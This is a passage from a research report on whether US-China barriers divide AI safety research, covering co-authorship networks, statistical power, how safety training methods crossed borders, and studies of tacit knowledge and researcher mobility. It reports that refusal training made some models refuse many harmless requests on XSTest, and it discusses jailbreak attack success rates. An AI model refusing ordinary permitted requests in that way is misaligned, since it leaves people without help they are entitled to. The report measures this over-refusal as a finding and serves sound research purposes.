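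According to Zhao and colleagues, the separation between the two communities extends to ethics. Duke University stopped distributing a video dataset because its researchers had not obtained consent from the students they filmed, but researchers in China kept using it. Zhao and colleagues think American researchers missed a chance to argue the point with the Chinese researchers, though they concede that nobody can know whether it would have worked.

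### Whether a few people hold the two sides together

The number of joint papers does not show how many people connect two communities. A hundred joint papers might come from a hundred separate collaborations or from three prolific professors, and in the second case a few refused visas could end most of the contact. Roytburg and Miller (2025) developed a way to test this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, though they studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, not the one between countries.

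They collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences since 2020 and linked any two authors who had written a paper together, keeping the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In 83.1% of the links, both authors were safety researchers or both were ethics researchers. They then looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ben is the broker between Ana and Chloe. The best-connected 1% of authors were brokers in 58% of these chains.

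Roytburg and Miller tested this by deleting the best-connected authors and measuring again. Removing 100 of them raised the share of links within one side to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. After 100 were removed, the top 1% of authors no longer carried any of the chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the two fields is fragile and depends on a handful of people.

Their controls support a milder conclusion. They repeated the test after randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels, and again after randomly rewiring the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. In the shuffled networks, the top 1% of authors still carried 52.9% of the chains, and after 100 deletions this fell to zero in both kinds of random network, as it had in the real one. The same collapse therefore happens in any network with a few very well-connected authors. Better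 evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

Applying the test to blocs would mean labeling authors by where they work rather than by what they study. If deleting 100 people raised the share of links within one bloc far more than it did in the shuffled networks, contact between the United States and China would depend on those people. If the share barely changed, many independent ties would connect the two countries, and barriers that stop particular individuals would do less harm.

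However, barriers do not necessarily stop the best-connected authors. A more realistic test would delete people with past jobs or degrees in both countries, or staff at the Chinese companies whose engineers reportedly need permission to travel. Even this would overstate the damage, because it assumes that people who cannot travel lose all their co-authors. Since 11 groups wrote much of China's frontier safety research in 2024, a high dependence on a few people would not be surprising.

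### A test that could settle the question

A direct study would start with two lists of safety papers, one based on a broad definition like ETO's and the other on a narrow one like Silva's. If only the broad list showed a split, the split might be in fairness or robustness research rather than in alignment. Readers from both countries should check a sample by hand, because Chinese authors may describe similar work in different terms. For instance, the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

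The researchers would then record where each author works from the first page of the paper. This would avoid most of the losses that Zhao and colleagues had when they used an outside database. They should keep company laboratories and joint papers, code Microsoft's Beijing staff as working in China, and put people with posts in both countries in a separate group. They should also treat Singapore separately. It is not among the ten largest producers in ETO's safety data, but it ranks seventh for highly cited articles and may connect the two blocs.

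A study would measure collaboration as the ratio of actual to expected joint papers, taking the expected number from randomised networks like those of Gallo and colleagues. It could measure citations with the ratio calculated above from Zhao and colleagues' figures, which was 2.8 for NeurIPS. Both measures need several years of data and a comparison, such as the same ratios for the US and Germany, or for papers on other subjects at the same conferences.

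The study should report results both with and without matching papers by topic. Matching keeps ordinary differences in interest from being mistaken for a split. But it would hide the damage if barriers push alignment researchers onto different topics. Some American scientists with Chinese partners did change subjects when political pressure rose.

The largest obstacle is the number of papers. The three conferences in the 2026 classification accepted 744 safety papers in 2025. In the previous section's count for NeurIPS, about 3% of all papers had authors in both countries. If the same rate holds for safety, those 744 papers include about 22 joint ones. Suppose the true rate then halved, and another year with 744 papers produced 11. The difference is 11 papers, and the usual estimate of chance variation in that difference is the square root of the two counts added together:

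z = (22 − 11) / √(22 + 11) = 11 / 5.7 ≈ 1.9

The conventional threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so even losing half of all collaboration would give a borderline result. Real counts would also vary around 22 and 11, so a study of this size would detect a true halving only about half the time. The table below gives the odds for larger samples, again assuming a starting rate of 3%.

| Safety papers in each period | Joint papers before | After a halving | Chance of detecting a halving | Chance of detecting a fall by a quarter |
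|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744 (three conferences, 2025) | 22 | 11 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,282 (Silva's ten conferences, 2025) | 38 | 19 | 73% | 22% |
| 1,530 | 46 | 23 | 80% | 25% |
| 7,100 | 213 | 107 | over 99% | 80% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. To detect a halving, they would need about 1,530 papers in each period, which is feasible if they pool several conferences or years. Detecting a fall of a quarter would take about 7,100 per period, three times as many safety papers as the three conferences have accepted since 2019. A finding of "no significant decline" at this scale would therefore be weak evidence that no decline had occurred.

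The field's growth will provide more papers to study in future years, but the same three conferences accepted only 26 safety papers in 2020, when Proclamation 10043 began. At a 3% rate, fewer than one of them would have been joint, so conference papers cannot provide a usable baseline from before most of the barriers. The broad definition covers enough papers for a baseline, but it includes a lot of work that few alignment researchers would consider part of their field.

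Citations offer far more data. If each of the 744 papers had 40 references, there would be almost 30,000 citations, enough to detect much smaller changes. References within a paper are not independent, because an author who knows one Chinese group's work will probably cite several of its papers. The analysis should therefore treat each paper, rather than each reference, as an independent observation. It should also exclude self-citations.

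Neither measure would be much use for studying evaluation research. Only 55 of the 2,328 conference safety papers were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and Silva found 11 in a different set of conferences. At a 3% rate, only one or two of the 55 would be joint papers over the entire period. Much of this work appears in reports by companies and government institutes, so a study of evaluation would need to collect those reports, record any named authors, and trace which tests and methods each report uses.

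If such a study found a widening gap, researchers would still have to find out why. They could repeat the comparison that Jia and colleagues made for life scientists, this time with safety researchers, starting when a new barrier is introduced. Because existing co-authors keep writing together, the study would have to run for years before a lack of change was good evidence that the barrier had no effect.

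### Shown, ruled out or not measured

No one has shown a split in alignment research. Records show China as the largest foreign partner of American safety authors as late as 2022, which rules out a complete break only up to then. A complete break since then is very unlikely, because WIRED still found joint US-China papers at NeurIPS in 2025, though its count covered all subjects, not just safety. No one has measured whether the two sides work together less than their sizes predict, or whether that gap is widening. It probably is widening, because Chinese output has grown quickly and Gallo and colleagues found a long-running divergence between the two countries in AI as a whole.

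There is too little data even to guess at patterns of co-authorship in evaluation research, but the content of the work is some evidence against a split. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for severe risks have moved closer to those in the United States. The laboratory could have done this by working with American co-authors, employing Chinese staff who had trained abroad, or reading American evaluators' published work.

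## What spreads through papers, code and open models

Published safety methods can pass between the blocs without anyone travelling, and several have done so since 2025, in both directions. Deliberative alignment, a training method from OpenAI, is the easiest to trace because a Chinese team adapted it within four months and described their changes. These cases come from alignment research, but the evidence on what happens when publications stop crossing a border comes from other sciences.

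### From OpenAI to Tsinghua

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published on 20 December 2024, explains how the company trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Earlier methods used safety rules only to label example answers, so a model had to infer the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the rules:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
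2. Give it requests together with the relevant safety rules, and record its reasoning and answers. Delete the rules from the records, and use a second model to filter out the poor ones.
3. Train the first model on the remaining records, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. Improve it by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring model that can see the rules rewards better answers.

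Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat this recipe exactly, though anyone who reads English can follow it, because the company used its internal policies and an unreleased model. Users of o1, the first o-series model, also could not see its full reasoning, and the second step requires a record of that reasoning.

A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model that shows its reasoning. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used R1 in place of OpenAI's model. R1 often complied with harmful requests, but its reasoning frequently mentioned the risks, so the researchers thought it mainly lacked clear instructions to refuse.

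| Step | What it takes | What Zhang and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Open publication, and someone looking | OpenAI's public paper |
| Reading | English | English, in which they also published |
| Reproducing | Safety rules and a model with visible reasoning | Their own instruction, and R1 |
| Adapting | Example requests, software, chips | Public sets of harmful requests, free training software, Nvidia A800 chips |
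| Testing | Benchmarks that others also use | StrongREJECT, XSTest and WildChat, all public |
| Citing | A habit of giving credit | A statement that deliberative alignment inspired the work |

Computing power was not much of an obstacle. Nvidia designed the A800 for China to comply with American export limits, and a university can afford to train models of this size for one pass through 15,000 records. OpenAI's final step would have needed much more computing power, and Zhang and colleagues left it out.

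Zhang and colleagues at first gave R1 separate policies for different categories of harm, as OpenAI had. But in its reasoning, R1 sometimes placed a dangerous request in a less strict category and then answered it, so they dropped the policies. Instead, they chose only requests that any model should refuse and told R1 to refuse clearly when it identified an obvious risk. They kept only the refusals and trained smaller DeepSeek models on them.

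The smaller models' mathematics and coding scores changed little, but their refusals changed a great deal on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Dangerous requests refused, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.5% | 85.5% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7 | 35.5% | 98.0% | 8.4% | 88.8% |
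| 8 | 24.5% | 87.0% | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| 14 | 24.5% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32 | 26.5% | 81.0% | 4.8% | 18.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals of harmless requests slight, which is hard to reconcile with the 7-billion row. OpenAI had reported that o1 resisted more of the malicious requests in StrongREJECT and refused fewer of the harmless ones in XSTest. The Chinese version reproduced only the first improvement, probably because its training records contained only refusals. The missing policies and reinforcement learning and the smaller models may also have contributed.

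*STAR-1* (2025), led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, came out in the same month and also had R1 write the reasoning, but it kept the category policies. The team wrote its own versions, based on the usage policies that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publish. So public documents could replace OpenAI's internal ones, and researchers in California relied on a Chinese model, as those in Beijing did.

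Later papers credit deliberative alignment as the source of the idea. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) calls it the first method of its kind and lists three groups that then built similar training data for DeepSeek's smaller models.

One of the institutions behind *RealSafe-R1* is Beihang University, whose graduates Proclamation 10043 probably bars from doing doctorates in the United States. They could still read OpenAI's paper and build on it, because no visa rule affected their access to it.

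### From Chinese laboratories to Meta and Maryland

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM built a safety method largely from Chinese components. They had noticed that a reasoning model tends to continue whatever line of thought it starts with. When they made four DeepSeek models continue from 200 words of reasoning written by a less safe model, the average safety score fell by 36.4%.

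The RECAP method deliberately puts bad reasoning into training. The model must continue from unsafe reasoning for some harmful requests and from overcautious reasoning for some harmless ones. It earns a high reward only if it recovers and answers well.

| Chinese component | Who made it | What Peng and colleagues changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two small reasoning models | DeepSeek | Trained them further for safety |
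| BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests | Peking University | Took 1,000 requests and added misleading reasoning to some |
| DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | ByteDance and Tsinghua University | Applied it only to what the model writes after the misleading part |

Compared with DAPO alone, RECAP improved safety scores by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. It also made the models more helpful on harmless requests. One of the two models began in the US as Meta's Llama. DeepSeek, in China, trained it on R1's output, and Peng and colleagues then trained it again.

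*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), a University of Maryland paper, used Chinese models to study OpenAI's method. The researchers had DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models write safe reasoning, then trained six smaller models from Alibaba, Meta and Google on it. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe answers left the trained model's internal state closer to that of the original model, so they generated eight answers to each request and chose the one whose internal state was furthest from the original's. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark.

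These papers show that every component was public, so a team with no personal contacts on the other side could have done the same work. Their authors may still have had such contacts. Roughly a third of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, so someone at Meta may well have known the people behind BeaverTails.

Much development outside China now starts from open Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to figures from the platform Hugging Face reported in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Automated systems can download the same model many times, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of users, and they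 don't measure how many of those users work on safety.

### When publications stopped crossing borders

The First World War is the best test of what happens when scientists lose access to each other's publications. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the split between the Allies and the Central Powers, whose leading scientific nation was Germany. It uses stamps in Harvard's library to work out how long foreign journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war and about 500 in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of most international conferences until 1926.

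Iaria and colleagues first examined the references in 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share for research from home. They describe this as a decline of about 85%, but it combines a fall in the enemy share with a rise in the home share. Since the home, allied and enemy shares add up to almost 100%, their estimates imply that the enemy share roughly halved, from about 26% to 13%.

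Iaria and colleagues conclude that scientists cited less of the enemy's newer research because they didn't know about it, rather than because they refused to cite the enemy for political reasons. A political refusal would also have reduced citations of enemy research from before the war, and those did not fall disproportionately. Flynn and colleagues used much the same reasoning for Chinese citations of American papers. The two camps' research also drifted apart. The similarity of their paper titles fell by half a standard deviation, relative to their similarity with papers from home.

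Iaria and colleagues used a difference-in-differences method to measure the effect on output. American biochemists had relied heavily on the best research from the Central Powers, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who depended on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who depended on the top 3% or 5%. The results held when they allowed for separate wartime trends in each field and camp, and when they left out chemists, many of whom were working on weapons.

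The war interrupted both journals and meetings, so the 30% cannot be attributed to journals alone. The timing is weak evidence that meetings also mattered and that restoring the journals was not enough. By the early 1920s the German chemistry journal was reaching Harvard in about 100 days, yet the citation gap was 25 points during the boycott, compared with 22 during the war. The evidence is weak because the difference between the two gaps is within the margin of error, and papers from the early 1920s would still have cited research published during the war.

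Book translations are a second historical measure. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) uses data on about 800,000 translations to study the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. After the collapse, translations from Western languages into those of communist countries roughly quadrupled and soon approached Western levels, while translations between communist countries' languages fell by two-thirds. Readers had evidently wanted Western books that the old system kept from them. But markets and borders opened at the same time, and a book can be translated without anyone putting it to use.

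Today's barriers are much milder for readers. An American alignment paper can be read in Beijing within minutes of its release, so neither historical estimate should be used as a forecast for AI safety. Iaria and colleagues point out that the main difficulty in accessing research is now picking out the best from millions of papers.

### A simulated American border

Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, tried to estimate through simulation what the United States would lose now from barriers to knowledge. He took 360,419 papers funded by the National Science Foundation and found the shortest chain of citations from each to a patent, which typically had three links. He then randomly deleted citations that crossed the US border and found the shortest remaining chain for each paper.

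| Cross-border citations deleted | Chains ending in US patents | Chains ending in foreign patents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up slightly | Down |
| 50% | Down 11% | Down 7% |
| 100% | Down 16% | Down 64% |

If half of these citations were lost, the United States would lose only about a ninth of its chains, because most ideas have more than one route. Esposito also reports that American "innovation productivity" would fall by half under complete isolation, and by more than half in AI. He defines it as the number of chains ending in American patents per American paper in those chains. Americans now write 54.7% of the papers in those chains, and under complete isolation they would have to write all of them. That alone would lower the measure by about 45% if the chains needed as many papers as before, so most of the fall follows from the definition.

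The simulation closes the border to every country, not only China, so an idea cannot travel through London or Toronto. It also measures patents, which matter little in alignment research. Its most useful result for AI safety is probably that moderate barriers do limited damage when knowledge has other routes, but it is unknown whether safety knowledge has as many.

### What readers cannot get

Much safety work at companies is never published. ETO's *Research Almanac* covers only public research, and ETO cannot tell how much commercial and military work it misses. OpenAI published its deliberative alignment method but kept the model and its training data private. In mid-2025 it released GPT-OSS-20B, an open model trained with the method. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies this model alongside DeepSeek and Qwen models, and a laboratory in either bloc could do the same.

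If a company publishes nothing, outside researchers can't read its work, whatever country they are from. Researchers from the company's own country can still apply for a job there, however, so mobility barriers probably hinder the spread of unpublished knowledge the most.

Researchers also hold back material that could help someone cause harm. For example, *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), a paper on getting models to follow detailed rules, limits its sensitive content to authorised researchers who accept strict ethical guidelines. This is sensible, but whoever grants access has to trust a stranger's institution, which is harder across a political divide. Testers also have a reason to keep answers secret, because models can look up published ones, as CAISI found with Cybench.

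Access to models is also becoming less certain on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026. That same week, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described talks between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new export limits.

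In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said the controls would apply to transferring a model or running it on foreign servers, but not to using one through a website, app or programming interface.

If Chinese companies could no longer release weights, foreign researchers could still put StrongREJECT's harmful questions to the newest Chinese models through an online service and count the refusals. But they would lose most of their ability to study why those models behave as they do, or to try out a remedy. The experiments at Tsinghua, Meta and Maryland all required the weights, either to retrain a model or to inspect its internal state.

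Open releases have continued so far. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear it could stop the outflow, but is not doing so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. If Beijing did stop the outflow, models that people have already downloaded would remain available but would quickly become outdated.

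The remaining gap is work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese. Translation software has made this work easy to read, but it is still hard to find because English-language databases such as ETO's mostly leave it out. The loss for alignment research may be modest, because Chinese teams that want foreign readers tend to write in English. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its tests for dangerous abilities in English, and in November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published an English-language risk framework for open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Official standards and advice written for Chinese companies are more likely to go unread abroad.

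### Whether reading is enough

Publication seems to be enough to spread a training method if the paper describes each step and an open model is available to try it on. The same is true of sets of example requests and of benchmarks with public questions and scoring. Publication is not enough to spread knowledge about a closed model, tests too dangerous to publish, or the know-how needed to get a model's best performance. Alignment research therefore probably spreads across borders through publication more easily than evaluation research does.

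The cases offer little evidence that researchers misunderstand papers when they have no contact with the people who wrote them. Zhang and colleagues understood OpenAI's method, tried the part with separate policies, and explained why they dropped it. Their models' excessive refusals do not look like the result of a cross-border misunderstanding, because a team in California apparently had the same problem. Peng and colleagues found that STAR-1, the Californian version, also made models less helpful on harmless requests. A conversation with someone at OpenAI might have saved both teams some trouble.

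Evaluation results are easier to misread, because a short verdict can leave out a change in the test. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none of the models tested for cyberattacks crossed the "yellow line", the lower of two warning lines. The 2026 update uses more complex hacking scenarios. A foreign official who had read only the 2025 summary could easily assume that the reassuring result still held under the harder tests.

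Readers can also correct published findings without meeting anyone. An earlier paper had suggested that training becomes less effective as the size difference grows between the model that writes the safe reasoning and the model that learns from it. Pathmanathan and Huang, who needed only open models and public data, tested more models and found no such simple relationship.

Published cases of reuse are mostly successes. A team that misread a foreign method and got no useful results would probably have published nothing, so nobody knows how often teams fail when they rely on reading alone.

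## What spreads through people and meetings

For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The parts were cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet several attempts to build the laser from written sources alone had failed, and nobody Collins interviewed had succeeded that way. The laboratories that got their lasers working had visited a laboratory that already had one, telephoned its staff or exchanged people with it.

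Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But often the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives the example of a heavy capacitor that had to be close to the laser's top electrode. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold it there, but someone with only the circuit diagram, which was correct, would naturally put it on the bench, and the longer lead would stop the laser from working.

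Contact could also have corrected false impressions. One British laboratory tried and failed to make laser electrodes from a set of equations, believing they had to be extremely precise. Another British laboratory shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The British universities rarely shared such tips because they saw each other as competitors, and they didn't get in touch even after hearing about one another. Freedom to visit doesn't necessarily spread know-how.

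AI evaluators can pass on their methods much more easily than laser builders can, because code can be copied exactly. If UK AISI posts the program that guides a model through a hacking exercise, a lab in Shanghai can run the same program. But current elicitation methods transfer poorly to new models and tasks. To adapt the program, the Shanghai testers would need to know which of its features mattered, and even the people who wrote it may not know.

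### A measurement that took twenty years to cross a border

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a case that crossed a political divide. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University reported measuring exceptionally high quality factors in sapphire, up to 400 million. The quality factor measures how slowly a material's vibrations die away. Western laboratories were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but they never measured a value above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, and it was also possible that the Russians had better crystals.

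In the summer of 1998 a group from the University of Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow group was convinced anyway because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. Three weeks of attempts on a Russian crystal gave a poor result, and the visitor, after checking his laboratory's notebooks, told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They were still convinced. He came back for another week in June 1999, and they measured more than 100 million, first on another Russian crystal and then on an American one. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

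The visitor mostly taught them patience, along with a few shortcuts. He would spend days making small changes to the set-up before he accepted a low reading. He saved time by using a poorer vacuum for trial runs, and he hung the crystal from a much shorter thread. A published diagram showed the short thread, but readers could easily have taken the diagram for a rough sketch.

Tests for dangerous abilities resemble this experiment in that many mistakes make the reading too low. A tester who gives up too early will report that a model is safer than it is. If the analogy holds, evaluators who never visit each other may lose their sense of how long to keep trying. They can at least avoid the argument about crystals, because testers in both blocs can download the same open model, and any difference in their results must then come from the method.

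The sapphire case only partly supports the value of visits. The Glasgow group trusted the result a year before they reproduced it, and they might also have trusted hosts who were equally careful but wrong. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial that retells the dispute, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Even Collins suggests that a small addition to published reports would make experiments easier to repeat.

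MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. They summarise their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

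Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years are a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge mattered. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain also took longer than the original project to build its own, which suggests that having the right people is not enough.

### What changes when a scientist moves

Case studies show that contact can matter, but not how much it matters on average. In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012) measured the average effect in medicine and biology. They traced the careers of 9,483 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen mainly for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 2,894 moved to an academic institution at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004.

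A new job can change the quality of a scientist's later work, so the study focused on articles published before the move. The researchers paired each article with one by a scientist who had not moved. Both articles came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had been cited at a similar rate before the move. One pair consists of two 1981 articles in *Cell* that had 73 and 67 citations by 1985. A year later Masayasu Nomura, who had led the work behind one of them, moved from Wisconsin to California. The researchers then applied the difference-in-differences method to each pair.

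The researchers found a match for 10,249 of 40,023 articles, and estimated the effect separately for the place the scientist had left and for the new one. Scientists who stayed had no new place, so the researchers assigned them one at random. They excluded self-citations. They then repeated the analysis for patents that cite the scientists' articles and for those that cite their patents.

| Average effect per article or patent per year | At the place left | At the new place |
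|---|---|---|
| Articles citing articles | +0.026 (not significant) | +0.069 |
| Patents citing articles | −0.026 | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Patents citing patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

After the move, academics at the old place cited the scientist's earlier articles about as often as before, while academics at the new place cited them more. The gain is small for any one article, but a scientist with 100 earlier articles would gain about seven extra citations a year at the new place. Inventors near the old place, however, cited the scientist's work less in their patents. Most patents belong to companies, and Azoulay and colleagues see the drop as a sign that companies depend more on talking to academics in person than other academics do.

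The move may not fully explain either result. Patent citations at the old location began to fall almost four years before the move, so the scientist may have left because local companies were losing interest. Citations at the new location began to rise two years before the scientist arrived. By then, movers' articles had 76% more citations there than stayers' articles had in their random locations. Universities evidently recruit people whose work they already know, and some of the later gain would probably have come without the move.

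The gain at the new place was larger in the internet era, at 0.164 citations a year for articles from 1995 to 2003, compared with 0.046 for those from 1975 to 1994. Other things changed over those years too, but easy access to papers clearly didn't make a scientist's presence irrelevant. Readers with more to choose from may rely more on the people around them to tell them what is worth reading.

On this evidence, the main loss from a blocked move is the readers the scientist would have gained. If American rules stop an established alignment researcher in Beijing from taking a job in California, colleagues in Beijing will probably know the researcher's work as well as ever, but Californians will miss out. American scientists already cite Chinese work less than its quality would predict, at least in chemistry. A student with no publications has no earlier work for new colleagues to discover,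 so the more important loss is what the student would have learned in California, which the study doesn't measure.

All the moves were within the United States, because the researchers dropped scientists who went abroad as too hard to track. Nomura's move from Wisconsin to California involved no change of language or government, and his former colleagues in Madison had no political reason to stop citing him. Some evidence suggests that the gain in readers also occurs across a bloc boundary. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025), a draft review of research on international science, cites a finding that Soviet scientists who emigrated after 1991, often to the United States, increased citations to Soviet-era work that readers there had largely overlooked.

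### Ties that outlast a move

People who move may also send knowledge back. In *Gone But Not Forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale studied inventors who had moved and checked which places produced the patents citing their later inventions. The published version reports that knowledge flows to an inventor's former location were about 50% greater than if the inventor had never lived there. The researchers attribute this to lasting relationships, many of them through institutions. Nearness can't explain it, since the inventors had already left.

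Such personal ties mattered most between different fields of technology, where people have fewer other ways to learn of each other's work. American and Chinese safety researchers share a field but go to different meetings and cite each other less than expected, so personal ties may be similarly valuable to them.

Companies can gain knowledge this way even when they lose staff. In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, Rosenkopf and Corredoira (2010) found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their employees. If AI companies behave similarly, China's travel approvals may keep its companies from learning about some foreign work, even as they protect the companies' secrets.

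Researchers can also carry knowledge home themselves. The Fulbright programme, an American scholarship scheme, requires foreign students to spend two years in their home country after their degree. Kahn and MacGarvie (2013), in *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?*, followed 249 Fulbright recipients with American doctorates and compared them with similar foreign graduates who were free to stay. Ganguli and MacGarvie summarise the results of this line of research:

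- Fulbright scientists had 57% more collaborations with researchers at home.
- If they came from a country with little science, each of their articles drew 152% more citations there than a comparable graduate's.
- If they came from a country with strong science, the difference in home citations was not significant.
- Returning to a richer country did not reduce their output. Those who moved to a country in the middle of the world income range had 44% fewer publications and citations.

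China's AI research is now strong, so Chinese returnees probably resemble the scientists from countries with strong science. Researchers in Beijing hardly need a returnee to tell them about OpenAI's papers, but a returnee might know how a Californian team runs its tests, and citations don't capture that kind of knowledge.

These comparisons are not very reliable. A comment published with Kahn and MacGarvie's *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* objects that Fulbright students don't seem to be a random sample of foreign students. A World Bank blog post calls the study the least convincing of the three papers it discusses. The programme also no longer supports contact between the two blocs, because President Trump ended Fulbright exchanges with China in 2020.

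Returnees seem to help most where colleagues have few foreign contacts. Ganguli and MacGarvie describe a study of African scientists who trained in the United States under an AIDS research programme. When one of them joined an institution at home, colleagues without links to leading foreign institutions published substantially more. In China, scientists recruited back through a government talent scheme raised their colleagues' output at lower-ranked universities but not at elite ones, where international collaboration fell. Much of China's frontier safety research comes from a few strong groups, such as Tsinghua's, where one more returnee might add little.

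### Short visits

The exchanges between Moscow and Glasgow lasted a week each, so even short visits can pass on a great deal. In *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration*, Cai, Liu and Wang (2025) examined China's decision to let in some foreigners without a visa. They counted the papers that Chinese and foreign researchers posted together each month on a large preprint server, where papers appear before formal publication. Fifteen countries, including Germany, France and Australia, joined the scheme between December 2023 and July 2024. The researchers compared them with 66 countries outside it, using data from July 2023 to November 2024.

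| Countries in the scheme | Estimated increase in joint papers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 14% | Yes |
| Far from China | 19% | Yes |
| Near China | 7% | No |
| Weaker in research | 28% | Yes |
| Stronger in research | 9% | No |

The percentages are converted from the study's statistical scale and are rough, because half of the monthly counts were zero or one joint paper. The server covers mathematics, physics and computer science, but there are no separate results for AI.

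The increase was already significant about a month after a country joined, which is suspiciously early, since two strangers could hardly meet, plan a project and write it up in that time. Visits may have helped existing partners finish their papers sooner. Flights to China and arrivals of foreigners also rose for countries in the scheme, which fits with travel being the cause. But travel was still recovering from the pandemic, and may have recovered faster for some countries than for others.

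The effect was weaker for countries that already wrote many conference papers with Chinese colleagues. Cai and colleagues interpret this as substitution, meaning that people who work together through conferences gain less from visa-free travel. The evidence is thin because it is based on joint conference papers rather than attendance, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Countries that are strong in research also tend to write more conference papers, so this result may largely repeat the finding that the effect was smaller for those countries.

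Liu works at the National Academy of Innovation Strategy, which belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology, the body that told Chinese researchers it would stop counting NeurIPS papers. An organisation that close to the government has some interest in finding that a government policy worked. The result held up under several other statistical methods, but an independent replication would be useful. The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI safety, because most countries with a large safety field are strong in research. The United States is not in the scheme.

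### A conference cancelled by a hurricane

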